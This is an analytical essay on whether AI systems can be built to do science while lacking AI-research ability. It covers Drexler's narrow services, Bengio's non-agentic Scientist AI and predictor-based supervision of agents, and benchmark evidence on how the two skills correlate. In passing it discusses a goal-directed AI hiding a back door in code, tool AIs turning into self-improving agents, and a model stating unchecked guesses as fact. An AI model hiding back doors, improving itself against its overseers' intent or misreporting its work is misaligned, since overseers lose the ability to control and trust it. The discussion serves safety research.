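An appendix describes how specialists could work together as an engineering department. One specialist discusses the requirements with the user in words and sketches, and another turns them into a physical specification. Others propose designs and test them in simulation, and a curator stores the best in a catalog for later use.

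Up to the second compression, this process withholds almost everything except AI research. By design, the tests ensure that the small learner can still improve AI. Drexler also expected the knowledge that compression can't remove to belong to the formal sciences, in which he includes mathematics, statistics and computer science. An AI researcher needs these subjects but can manage without most of what the process removes, such as history and biology.

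The second compression could produce a real inability. An AI specialized in ceramics that can't learn and has never encountered a training method would fail at AI research however an engineer worded the request, even if the engineer gave it the textbooks. Unlike the designs above, this one answers the worry that an AI without the skill could soon acquire it.

But a system that can't learn may not be able to do frontier science. Drexler's solution was the catalog, which lets the department build on its earlier designs while the specialists stay the same. That might well be enough for improving an aircraft over thousands of attempts. It seems less promising for a field that needs concepts nobody has yet, because the catalog can only store designs in forms somebody planned for.

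Drexler also acknowledged that safe specialists could add up to a system with practically unlimited abilities, and he saw problem-solving as a continuous range from designing a circuit to planning a strategy. His examples of possible specialists include a superintelligent computer architect. Such a system would be narrow, but if it designed better chips for training neural networks, it would be doing AI research as defined here.

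By 2019, Drexler had developed these ideas into a general picture of AI as a large collection of services, such as translation and aircraft design. AI development is another set of services, some of which build and upgrade the rest. He saw little reason for a system that designs aircraft to develop AI as well. Separating the two also lets developers test a product thoroughly before releasing it, because it won't rewrite itself afterwards.

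In this picture, a materials service can be bad at AI research while something else in the same economy is very good at it. Drexler expected each advance in automating AI development to help produce the next, without any single AI that improves itself. That could satisfy a company that just wants its chemistry product to stay as it was when tested. It is much less useful to a team trying to get ahead of stronger AI, since the ability left out of the team's own system would be available elsewhere.

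Commercial AI hasn't followed Drexler's picture of separate services very closely. Developers found that one large model trained on almost everything can translate, write programs and answer questions about chemistry. This suggests that separating the services is more expensive, because the cheapest way to get a system that is good at chemistry may be to train one that is also good at programming. It doesn't refute Drexler's claim that designers could separate them.

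### Scientist AI

The most developed recent proposal comes from the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and the other would use these theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio's group wanted the system to be generally intelligent but *non-agentic*, meaning that it has no goals of its own and no means of acting on them.

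Training would adjust the AI to fit a fixed collection of data, with no reward for anything that happens in the world after it answers a question. It would also favor short theories, so a theory ten bits longer than another would start out 1,024 times less probable. The group expected theories with a hidden goal to be longer and often less accurate. The AI would keep no memory between questions, so asking the same question twice would give the same answer.

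The AI could still do research, with people carrying out the experiments. It assigns a probability to each competing theory and proposes experiments likely to reduce the uncertainty. For example, suppose two explanations of why a crystal conducts electricity are equally likely, so there is one bit of uncertainty. An experiment provides no information if both explanations predict the same result, and the full bit if they always predict opposite results. If the result favors the correct explanation 90% of the time, the experiment provides about half a bit. People run the chosen experiment, add the result to the data, and repeat the process.

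The same calculation would work as well for two theories of why one training method works better than another as for two theories about crystals. Bengio's group thought that narrow versions might be enough for much of science, and suggested using a general Scientist AI to train smaller systems that know only the relevant fields. A narrow version for materials might lack the skill for AI research. But as in Drexler's proposal, its builders would first need a more general system, which may well have that skill.

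The general version of Scientist AI is supposed to do AI research. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists three main applications, one of which is helping people find out whether and how a safe superintelligent agent can be built. An AI with its own goals might propose code with a hidden back door if it did this work, but the paper argues that people could trust a Scientist AI to do it. It adds that the world might need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a rogue one. The design therefore aims for an AI that can be trusted with AI research and doesn't require one that is incapable of it.

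### Objections, and progress in 2026

Critics of non-agentic designs doubt that the systems would stay free of goals in ordinary use. A program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player if someone always plays its highest-rated move. An engineer could do much the same with a Scientist AI by listing a thousand changes to a training program and asking how likely each is to produce a better model. A short script could then run the ten most promising ones, add the results to the next round of questions, and repeat. The predictor and the script would together be doing AI research, even though neither has a goal of its own. Bengio's group acknowledges that feeding outputs and new observations back into the questions would turn the system into an agent, and wants to avoid this, but nothing in the system itself would stop an engineer from doing it.

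The essay *Tools want to become agents* argues that if an AI is asked for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available, the best plan may well be to use the AI itself, since it is one of those resources and might be able to improve itself. For example, if a team asks for the fastest route to a new ceramic, the correct answer could be to train a stronger version of the materials AI. The 2025 proposal partly addresses this by phrasing questions as though the AI had no influence on the world, and by treating the AI's own computations as off limits when it designs experiments. This should rule out plans that change the AI's code, but it doesn't obviously rule out a plan to train a different network.

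*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems able to act will outcompete systems that only answer questions, because they will be both faster and more intelligent. If a person who approves each decision accounts for half the time a process takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the process. It argues that an AI able to choose which data to learn from, how long to think, and how to adjust its own structure will learn better than one that can't. If this is right, the best AI for science would already be doing some AI research on itself.

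The essay's simplest proof is that an agent can always decline to act, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best non-agent. That seems correct if the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. But the proof doesn't show how much better the agent would be. A team with a long lead might accept a fairly large disadvantage from using a non-agent, though companies in close competition probably wouldn't.

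In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published a more mathematical case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They consider a predictor that learns from carefully labeled statements. If an author wrote that a material is stable, the data record that the author wrote it, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether it is true. This should make the predictor explain what people say and want without imitating them. Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never favors one version of the predictor because of what would happen after people used that version.

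Bengio and colleagues' main result limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. That chance is at most *C* × *R*, where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all those that fit the data about equally well, and *C* is the most that training could multiply this share. For illustration, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that both quantities should be small, because a predictor could cause the harms they consider only by giving many false answers that are consistent with each other, and training never rewards it for that. The theorem doesn't establish either quantity for a real system.

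If the argument holds, it is good evidence that the predictor wouldn't try to improve AI on its own initiative, but it isn't evidence about whether the predictor could help somebody else do so. The proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build around the predictor. The group has also listed the requirements for labeling the data but hasn't finished an algorithm that does it. A laboratory using the system for science would need to add new experimental results to the data without feeding the consequences of the AI's answers back into the current training run, so it would presumably have to add the results between runs.

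*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that if a Scientist AI is feasible, so is an "Engineer AI" that only designs devices. Each design would come with a proof that it is safe enough, which ordinary, non-AI software would check. The devices explicitly include computer programs, so they could include one that trains a successor AI. The checker would reject that program only if someone had written a requirement that ruled it out.

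*AI Safety* (2026) uses the predictor to supervise other systems. When an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, for example, the predictor estimates the benefits and harms, and a separate software layer decides whether to allow it. With the right thresholds, this could block changes to training code. That would enforce a rule against AI research, but the supervised AI could still be as skilled at such research as any other.

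Scientist AI is much further along in theory than in practice. LawZero is the nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to build it, with $40 million from donors. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The system will first be used to check the actions of other companies' AIs. Demonstrating this use wouldn't test whether a Scientist AI can make discoveries that human experts haven't.

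### What each design leaves open

| Design | What it withholds | Could it still help with AI research? | Main open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-algorithm agent | Changes to itself | Yes, including by training other networks | Can a project give up self-improvement and still finish first? |
| Subject-limited search | Unapproved searches in other fields | Yes, after approval or as part of simulation work | Where does materials science end? |
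| STEM AI | Models of people | Yes, since machine learning is a STEM subject | Can developers remove machine learning and keep the science? |
| Drexler's specialists | Knowledge and learning beyond one job | Probably not, for one fixed specialist in materials; yes, for the whole collection | Can a fixed specialist reach the frontier? |
| Scientist AI | Goals, actions and memory between questions | Yes, and its designers intend it to | Who controls the questions and the software around it? |

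## Step-by-step comparison of materials research and AI research

Several of these designs depend on a boundary between materials science and AI research. Comparing a real project from each field shows how much of the work needs the same skills. Much of the overlap comes from one tool, a neural network that replaces a quantum-mechanical calculation.

### Predicting energies and forces

To find out whether a crystal will hold together, or how easily lithium moves through a battery, a materials scientist needs the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. Scientists usually calculate these with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics. One calculation can take hours, and the time grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so ten times as many atoms take about a thousand times as long.

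A *machine-learned interatomic potential* is a neural network trained on the results of many DFT calculations to predict what DFT would give. It takes the position and element of every atom and returns the energy. The force on an atom follows from how the energy changes as that atom moves. Each atom mostly affects its near neighbors, so computing time grows only in proportion to the number of atoms.

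*UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of these potentials from Meta and reports that such models cut a calculation from hours to less than a second. Berkeley Lab's *Computational Chemistry Unlocked* (2025) reports a 10,000-fold speedup. *FragmentFlow* (2026), a study of chemical reactions, used UMA to calculate energies in seconds, where traditional methods needed several hours.

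Speed matters because a simulation of moving atoms repeats the calculation thousands or millions of times. At an hour per step, a million steps would take 114 years. The small UMA model runs about 16 steps per second for a thousand atoms on one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that most AI training uses, so it would finish a million steps in about 17 hours.

Somebody still has to run the DFT calculations that the network learns from. The largest set of molecules used to train UMA took six billion processor-hours, according to Berkeley Lab. That much computing makes sense because thousands of researchers can then use the same network.

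The predictions aren't always good. *UniFFBench* (2025) compared several general-purpose potentials with experimental measurements. Two older ones, CHGNet and M3GNet, failed in more than 85% of cases, while two others completed 95–97% of them.

### A search for new superconductors

*Guided Diffusion for the Discovery of New Superconductors* (Prakash, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes a project led from the University of Florida that went from a target to finished samples. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance below a critical temperature. The group wanted reasonably stable metals with a critical temperature above 5 kelvin (about −268 °C).

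To generate candidates, the researchers trained a network on almost two million crystal structures until it could turn random noise into a plausible new crystal, much as image generators turn noise into pictures. They then fine-tuned it on 7,183 superconductors so that they could specify a critical temperature. This worked for 10 kelvin, but when they specified 110 kelvin, far above anything in the fine-tuning data, the network still produced crystals with low critical temperatures.

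The group generated 200,000 crystals, of which 34,027 were distinct and new. They screened these starting with the tests that needed the least computation. A ready-made potential and other neural networks cut the list to 9,167. DFT calculations of each crystal's energy and vibrations cut it to 1,818. Estimates of the critical temperature, ending with the most computationally intensive one, left 773.

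Choosing which of these to make required knowledge of chemistry and of old papers. The group dropped compounds of two elements, because others had explored those thoroughly, and kept materials that could be made quickly by melting the elements together in an electric arc. It also dropped relatives of one famous family of superconductors. The calculations gave a transition temperature of 36 kelvin for one of these relatives, but experiments on a very similar material in 1982 had found less than about 21 kelvin.

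The researchers made 18 materials, and nine were superconducting above 4.2 kelvin. But X-ray measurements showed that the predicted crystals had generally not formed. Most of the samples were disordered mixtures or known compounds.

The group's explanation is that a calculation can only compare a new crystal with competitors already recorded. In rarely studied combinations of elements, a crystal may look stable only because nobody has found the more stable ones, so the network may have been finding gaps in the database. Prakash and colleagues suggest adding failed syntheses to the training data and retraining the network.

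Their project used a ready-made potential, but other projects have to train their own, and AI can now do much of this work. In *MatClaw*, Zhang and Yakobson (2026) built a scaffold that lets a language model write and run its own programs on a computing cluster. They had the model study a crystal whose electric polarization can be reversed with a voltage. The model trained a potential over repeated rounds of simulation and retraining, and in a separate task it estimated the temperature at which the crystal loses its polarization.

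The model wrote code reliably but had trouble with judgments such as how long a simulation should run, which researchers learn from experience and seldom write down. Zhang and Yakobson closed these gaps by having the model study the literature and giving it some rules from an expert.

MatClaw also keeps a text file of lessons from failed runs and rereads it before every step. Both the model and its users can edit the file. One lesson is to upload the input files before starting a job on a remote computer. Keeping such a file is a mild form of self-improvement, and any careful scientist does the same with a notebook.

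### UMA as an AI research project

UMA is a tool for chemists, but building it was AI research. Wood and colleagues wanted a network that could learn from half a billion atomic structures without becoming too slow to use.

They proposed a change to the network's structure. An ordinary layer multiplies its input *x* by one matrix of weights. Theirs has several matrices, *W*₁, *W*₂ and so on, and mixes them in proportions *α*₁, *α*₂ and so on that depend mainly on which elements are present:

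*y* = *α*₁(*W*₁*x*) + *α*₂(*W*₂*x*) + … = (*α*₁*W*₁ + *α*₂*W*₂ + …)*x*

Both forms give the same answer. Because the elements don't change while the atoms move, a program can mix the matrices once, before the simulation starts, and use the single resulting matrix from then on. The medium-sized model has 1.4 billion weights but calculates with only about 50 million of them.

The team added this to an existing network and tested small models with 1 to 128 matrices per layer. They then did sets of training runs that used equal compute but divided it differently between network size and data. They fitted curves to the results to estimate how large a network to build with their full budget of around 10²² arithmetic operations. The curves also showed that the new structure could match the old one with about 2.5 times fewer active weights.

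For the large runs, they split the network and the data across many GPUs. Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 sped up training, but using 16 bits throughout made predictions up to 20–50% less accurate, depending on the task. The team traced the problem to numerical precision and fixed it by training mostly in 16 bits and finishing in 32.

A team working on a language model would follow much the same steps, but with text instead of atoms and far more compute. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or two thousand times UMA's compute budget.

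### Which skills the two share

| Step | Materials project | AI project | Is the skill shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a target | A stable metal that superconducts above 5 kelvin | Lower error for the same compute | Mostly |
| Read the literature | Known compounds and earlier experiments | Earlier networks and training methods | The reading is, the subject knowledge isn't |
| Propose something new | Swap elements, or train a crystal generator | Change the network, data or training method | Partly, and fully where the proposal comes from a trained network |
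| Implement it | Write simulation and training code | Write training code | Yes |
| Test it cheaply | Train or reuse a potential and screen candidates | Do small training runs | Yes |
| Predict the expensive result | From a small simulated crystal to a real sample | From small runs to a large one | The statistics are, the sources of error aren't |
| Run the large computation | Many simulations on a cluster | One training run across many GPUs | Partly |
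| Make and measure | Melt, cool, take X-rays | Run benchmarks on the finished model | No |
| Diagnose failures | Wrong crystal, missing competitors | Numerical errors, faulty chips, bad data | The reasoning is, the causes aren't |

The materials project needs nearly all the skills that a small AI project does, plus chemistry and laboratory work. A team planning a limited AI would prefer the opposite, with most of the unshared skills needed only for the AI project.

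Current models also seem to be weakest at what is specific to materials science. In *Material Discovery Bench*, a 2026 test by the start-up Discovered Materials, seven models searched for new insulating materials that could carry heat out of stacked computer chips. They found more than 500 candidates with promising calculated properties, but when they had to propose a recipe for making each one, only one recipe was plausible. Another language model, calibrated by human experts, graded the recipes and rejected most of the rest as critically flawed.

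Models do better when they are given the results of their attempts. In *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026), people and language models wrote recipes, a laboratory tried them, and both got the results before writing more. Together they discovered a barium-platinum oxide with a previously unreported crystal structure. AI can therefore help with synthesis, but each attempt still requires a laboratory experiment, whereas a small training run needs only a computer.

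### What science loses without machine learning

Suppose the team avoids the overlap by forbidding its materials AI to use any machine learning, including ready-made models. An earlier project by some of the same Florida researchers gives an idea of what the team would lose. In *Developing a Complete AI-Accelerated Workflow for Superconductor Discovery*, Gibson, Hire and colleagues (2025) produced 1.22 million candidates by swapping elements in known crystals, which takes no machine learning. Trained networks then cut the list to 5,600, taking seconds per candidate and using no DFT calculations.

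A network that predicts superconductivity saved the most computation by cutting 822,000 candidates to 15,000. Without it, the group would have had to use DFT to check the stability of all 822,000, then calculate the critical temperature of each one that passed. If the candidates had passed at the same rate as the 15,000 did, nearly 40,000 would have needed the critical temperature calculation, the most computationally demanding step, compared with 390 in the actual project.

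The AI could still search a much shorter list. Gibson and colleagues made two of their predicted materials, and both were new superconductors, though only below 3.2 and 4.3 kelvin. Both were made by replacing some of the niobium in a known superconductor with hafnium, a substitution a good chemist might have tried anyway.

A better understanding of the physics can also replace some of the computation. *AI-accelerated metallized σ-bonding screening for superconductor discovery* (2026) uses a feature of a material's chemical bonds as an early sign of superconductivity, which avoids the full calculation for every candidate. But it still used a neural network to calculate that feature quickly enough to screen two million materials.

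Losing machine learning would hurt simulation more than searching. DFT is far too slow to follow thousands of atoms through millions of steps, which designing a molecular machine might require. Older, hand-fitted formulas are fast, but each usually covers only a few kinds of material, and many can't handle chemical bonds that break and form. An AI without machine learning would have to replace many of these simulations with laboratory experiments.

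A milder rule that let the AI use existing models but not train any would lose much less. *ILMlip* (2026) points out that general-purpose potentials, trained on data covering most of the periodic table, already serve users who have no training data of their own. But these potentials can be poor at the exact thing a project needs. In *High-Throughput NEB for Li-Ion Conductor Discovery via Fine-Tuned CHGNet Potential* (2025), fine-tuning made a potential significantly better at predicting how easily lithium ions move through crystals. Frontier science is especially likely to need fine-tuning because it deals with materials missing from existing data.

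The operators could do the fine-tuning themselves whenever the AI requested it. Training a potential with standard software is routine, so this might cause only a short delay.

### The Mythos 5 genomics project

So far, the AI research in these science projects has mostly used methods that people designed. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a case in which an AI also designed the model. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 but with some of its safeguards lifted, worked on a genomics problem for over a week with only high-level input from people.

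The aim was to identify cells that do the same job in different animals, even distantly related ones. Mythos 5 assembled data on millions of cells from 138 species, then designed and trained a neural network for the task. Its network outperformed one 100 times larger that had recently been published in the journal *Science*.

The result can't have come from a bigger network, so it probably came from a better design, better data or both. Choosing these well is a large part of AI research. Some of the choices may have been specific to biology, such as how to match up the genes of a fish and a mouse, and those wouldn't help anyone train a language model. But Mythos 5 did most of the steps in the table's AI column, from proposing a network to comparing it with the best existing one.

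Nobody had to ask Mythos 5 to advance AI, because training a better network was the way to answer the biological question. A rule against designing neural networks would have prohibited this approach.

### What only frontier AI development needs

Developing a leading language model is still much harder than developing a small network for cells or crystals, because it also takes very large training runs, software written for particular chips, and knowledge that companies keep to themselves.

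Large training runs are difficult mainly because so many chips have to work together. In a typical run, the GPUs have to combine their corrections to the weights at every step, so one faulty chip can stop all of them. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 language models reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Materials simulations can also be large. DeepModeling (2026), a project that develops potentials, reports simulating two billion atoms on a thousand GPUs. But in a simulation, each GPU can handle one region of the material and exchange data mostly with its neighbors.

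A capable computational scientist could probably learn the methods in a few months, since papers and free software cover most of them. Brandon Wood, a lead author of UMA, had worked in the Berkeley laboratory of Kristin Persson, who leads a major materials database. His team at Meta split up UMA's training using several of the same methods as language-model developers. Learning to diagnose problems in a run on 16,000 GPUs is harder, because it is hard to practice without access to such a cluster.

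Scientific training runs are also growing. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 500 billion tokens representing gene activity in cells, compared with about 300 billion tokens of text for GPT-3. An AI that helps with such projects could learn much of how to train a language model, though at a smaller scale than today's leading models.

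Chip-level software is probably the easiest of the three for an AI to learn. The work is rewriting calculations so that a GPU spends less time moving numbers in and out of memory. A programmer can check within minutes whether a new version gives the same answer and how much faster it runs, so an AI can try many versions. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes a general-purpose research model that sped up more than 30 biology models about fourfold on average, in just under four weeks. The goal was to make protein design cheaper, but the same skill can make language models cheaper to run.

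Company know-how is the hardest knowledge to get by study alone. It includes which mixture of text to train on, how to adjust the settings as a run gets larger, and which promising ideas turned out not to work. An AI can't deduce much of this, however intelligent it is, for the same reason that Drexler's learner couldn't deduce Chinese vocabulary.

Finding such things out by experiment can be expensive even for experts. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", the 2020 paper that Kaplan co-led, advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger networks. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and concluded that developers should increase the data as fast as the number of weights. Anyone can now read about this result in an afternoon. But a lack of know-how that is still secret could hold the materials AI back for quite a while, as long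 as its builders kept that know-how out of its training data and files.

This would make it harder for the materials AI to build a rival to the best language models. It would do much less to stop the AI from fine-tuning a copy of itself, which takes ordinary training software and far less compute than training a model from scratch.

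## Benchmark evidence on whether the two skills rise together

Materials research and AI research share many steps, but test scores are more direct evidence of how closely the two skills go together in real AI systems. If models that are good at science are nearly always good at AI research too, a team that wants a model good only at science is trying to build something unusual.

### One number for many tests

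A *benchmark* is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula behind it:

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The function *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when *x* is 0, so a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty matches its ability.

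A program adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the group set one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

The models and scores in this table are invented:

| Invented model | Science test | AI research test | Fitted ability |
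|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 12% | 0 |
| Q | 73% | 50% | 1 |
| R | Not taken | 88% | 2 |
| S | 88% | 12% | About 0.5 |

The science test is the reference, with difficulty 0 and slope 1. P's 50% gives it an ability of 0, and Q's 73% gives it an ability of 1, because *σ*(1) is about 0.73. On the AI research test, P's 12% is *σ*(−2) and Q's 50% is *σ*(0). So *α*(0 − *D*) = −2 and *α*(1 − *D*) = 0, which gives a difficulty *D* of 1 and a slope *α* of 2. R's 88% on the same test is *σ*(2), so 2(*C* − 1) = 2 and its ability *C* is 2. The formula predicts that R would also get 88% on the science test, which it never took. The index can therefore compare models that took different tests.

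S is the model the materials team wants. Its science score alone implies an ability of 2, and its AI research score alone implies an ability of 0. If the two curves stay as they are, the best single estimate is about 0.5, which predicts 62% on science and 27% on AI research. Both predictions are far from S's actual scores. In real data, a materials AI that was bad at AI research would produce similarly large prediction errors.

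Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for an average of 81% of the differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham that found a second component, which he called "Claudiness", combining strong coding with poor vision and mathematics. Developers can evidently make a model somewhat better at some skills and worse at others than the formula predicts. A materials AI would need to be weak at coding relative to its other skills, probably by a much wider margin than the differences seen here.

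### How much a general factor explains

A *general factor* is a single number for each model that statistically accounts for much of its score on many different tests. Researchers usually look for one by finding the weighted average of the scores that captures the most variation between models. If *k* tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the average captures a share of (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of that variation. With twelve tests, the share is 8% if the tests are unrelated and 81% if they correlate at 0.79.

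In three papers from 2024, a single factor accounted for much more of the variation in models' benchmark scores than it would if the tests were unrelated. In "Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance", Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that one component captured about 80% of the variation, and three together captured about 97%. In "Safetywashing", Richard Ren and colleagues found that one component captured about 75%, and used it to check whether benchmarks meant to measure safety were mostly measuring general ability. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 models on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 and a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence, because it looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

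Studies of newer models report similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. The first component captured 79.4% of the variance.

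Test scores correlate partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. Zhu therefore removed the part of each score that release date predicts. In a three-factor analysis, the first factor's share of the tests' shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty was large enough that the true drop could be zero. The method follows Ryan Kearns, who adjusted for model size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). According to Zhu, that adjustment lowered the average correlation between tests in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48. Scores still correlate among models of similar age or size, but less strongly.

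The general factor may also be weakening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the factor explained 90% of the variance on five benchmarks, compared with the 40–60% typical of human intelligence tests. On a set of four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after models trained to reason at length arrived in late 2024. But the later figure comes from only four models, so it is only weak evidence of a decline.

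In most of these studies, the general factor leaves roughly 20–35% of the variation in scores unexplained. That remainder is partly real skill in particular areas and partly noise. Zhu tried to predict scores on economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, from the other benchmarks. A single average accounted for 77% of the variation and three factors for 81%, but this small gain disappeared with some prediction methods.

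A strong general factor also leaves more room for individual differences than it seems to. If two tests correlate at 0.79, one predicts about 62% of the variance in the other. Among models with the same score on the first test, the standard deviation of scores on the second is still about 60% of what it is across all models. A model could easily be somewhat worse at AI research than its science score suggests, but the materials team needs it to be drastically worse.

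None of these researchers set out to compare science with AI research. Krakauer's data come fairly close because they include graduate-level science questions and short programming tasks. The next component after the general factor separated science and advanced mathematics from programming and school arithmetic, but it explained only 7% of the variance. Scores on programming and on a hard general-knowledge test were almost uncorrelated (0.04), though Krakauer allowed such comparisons with as few as five models.

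### The scores of Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the genomics project, reports results in both AI research and biology. Some of these results come from tasks much closer to real research.

One task is to speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic scores this by dividing the original training time by the AI's best time that passes every correctness test. Over about 30 attempts, Mythos 5 made training 69.61 times faster on average, so a run that took 70 minutes would finish in about one minute. Claude Opus 4, from 2025, made it 3.95 times faster on the same hardware.

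The task belongs to a suite in which Anthropic estimates how many hours of human work a given score represents. The suite no longer separates recent models well, so the system card lists only these five tasks:

| Task | Mythos 5 | Human threshold | Human work it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up chip-level software | 431 times | 300 times | 40 hours |
| Forecast a time series (error, lower is better) | 4.51 | 5.3 | 40 hours |
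| Speed up training of a small language model | 69.61 times | 4 times | 4–8 hours |
| Train a controller for a four-legged robot | 29.54 | 12 | 4 hours |
| Write a compiler (share of complex tests passed) | 85.3% | 90% | 40 hours |

Mythos 5 passed the human threshold on every task in the suite except the compiler task. But each threshold represents at most a week of one person's work, on a task with a clear score. Anthropic concluded that the model wasn't close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones, and that AI was still well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. It found that AI helped mostly with engineering rather than research judgment.

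Scores also depend on how hard a model works at the task. Claude Opus 4.8 sped up training by an average of 32.64 times, compared with 50.67 for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. It usually stopped after one round of improvements, but its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. Opus 4.8 mostly used its skill less consistently, but a team that saw only the average might conclude that it had lost some of that skill.

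METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested an early version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions. On a separate, open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks weren't hard enough to establish an upper limit on its abilities.

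Mythos 5 was strong in biology too. In one exercise, teams of a biologist and someone skilled at using language models had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. In another test, the model predicted measurements of RNA sequences better than 90% of the 57 people who had taken the same test.

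The RNA result complicates any comparison of the two skills because the task involved building a predictive model from training data, as many modern science tasks do. Some of the correlation between science scores and AI research scores will therefore come from tests that measure both skills.

### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

Besides writing code and running experiments, researchers have to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates this skill from programming by dividing the work between two AI agents. The model under test, in the role of Researcher, describes experiments in words and reads reports of the results. A second model, the same one in every run, writes the code and runs the experiments.

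TasteVal has eight AI research tasks, such as training language models and selecting the data for them. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor and 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task, working with the same AI programmer. The best human attempt on each task became the standard.

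A model's score measures how much computing it saves. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a result and the model needed 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost about $280, and a human attempt cost about $9,100. The leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

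Whether progress appears to be speeding up depends on the measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the models' final results, ignoring how quickly each model reached them, they found a doubling every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. The tasks are also unusually tidy, because each attempt gets a fast and accurate score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores on four tasks, the efficiency of two Claude models fell by roughly half, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

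TasteVal also links AI research ability to general ability. Since December 2025, a model's efficiency at choosing experiments has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the ECI. A model with a lead of about nine points would therefore be four times as efficient, an advantage that would have required a lead of about 31 points on the earlier trend. Two straight lines, one for each period, account for 95% of the variation.

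The fit is close, but the ECI measures general ability rather than science. Release date fits just as well, with two lines accounting for 96%. The result would be expected if a general ability drives skill at experiments, but also if developers have been improving everything at once.

### Whether a shared weakness means a shared ability

Anthropic's biology testers described two main weaknesses in Mythos 5. The model combined published ideas well but rarely produced new ones, and users needed expertise to tell its promising suggestions from speculation. It also showed poor strategic judgment, tending to accept the user's framing of a problem and sometimes carrying out plans after identifying flaws in them.

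The judgment problem looks much like what METR saw in AI research, where the model focused on the wrong measures and information. Anthropic's own examples are less similar. In a sample of 886 everyday uses, the most frequent problem it lists was stating an unchecked guess as fact, which happened 41 times. That is more a lack of care than poor strategy. Anthropic also chose examples from engineering, where a lack of original ideas would be harder to notice.

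TasteVal offers some evidence on new ideas in AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 final submissions from 18 models, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either. Combining known methods may just be the sensible way to improve a score with 40 hours of computing.

Other tests suggest that models are worse at choosing research than at carrying it out:

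- Zhong, Xu and colleagues, in *IdeaTaste* (2026), had models read the literature up to 2025 and propose research, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches.
- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies in political economy than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

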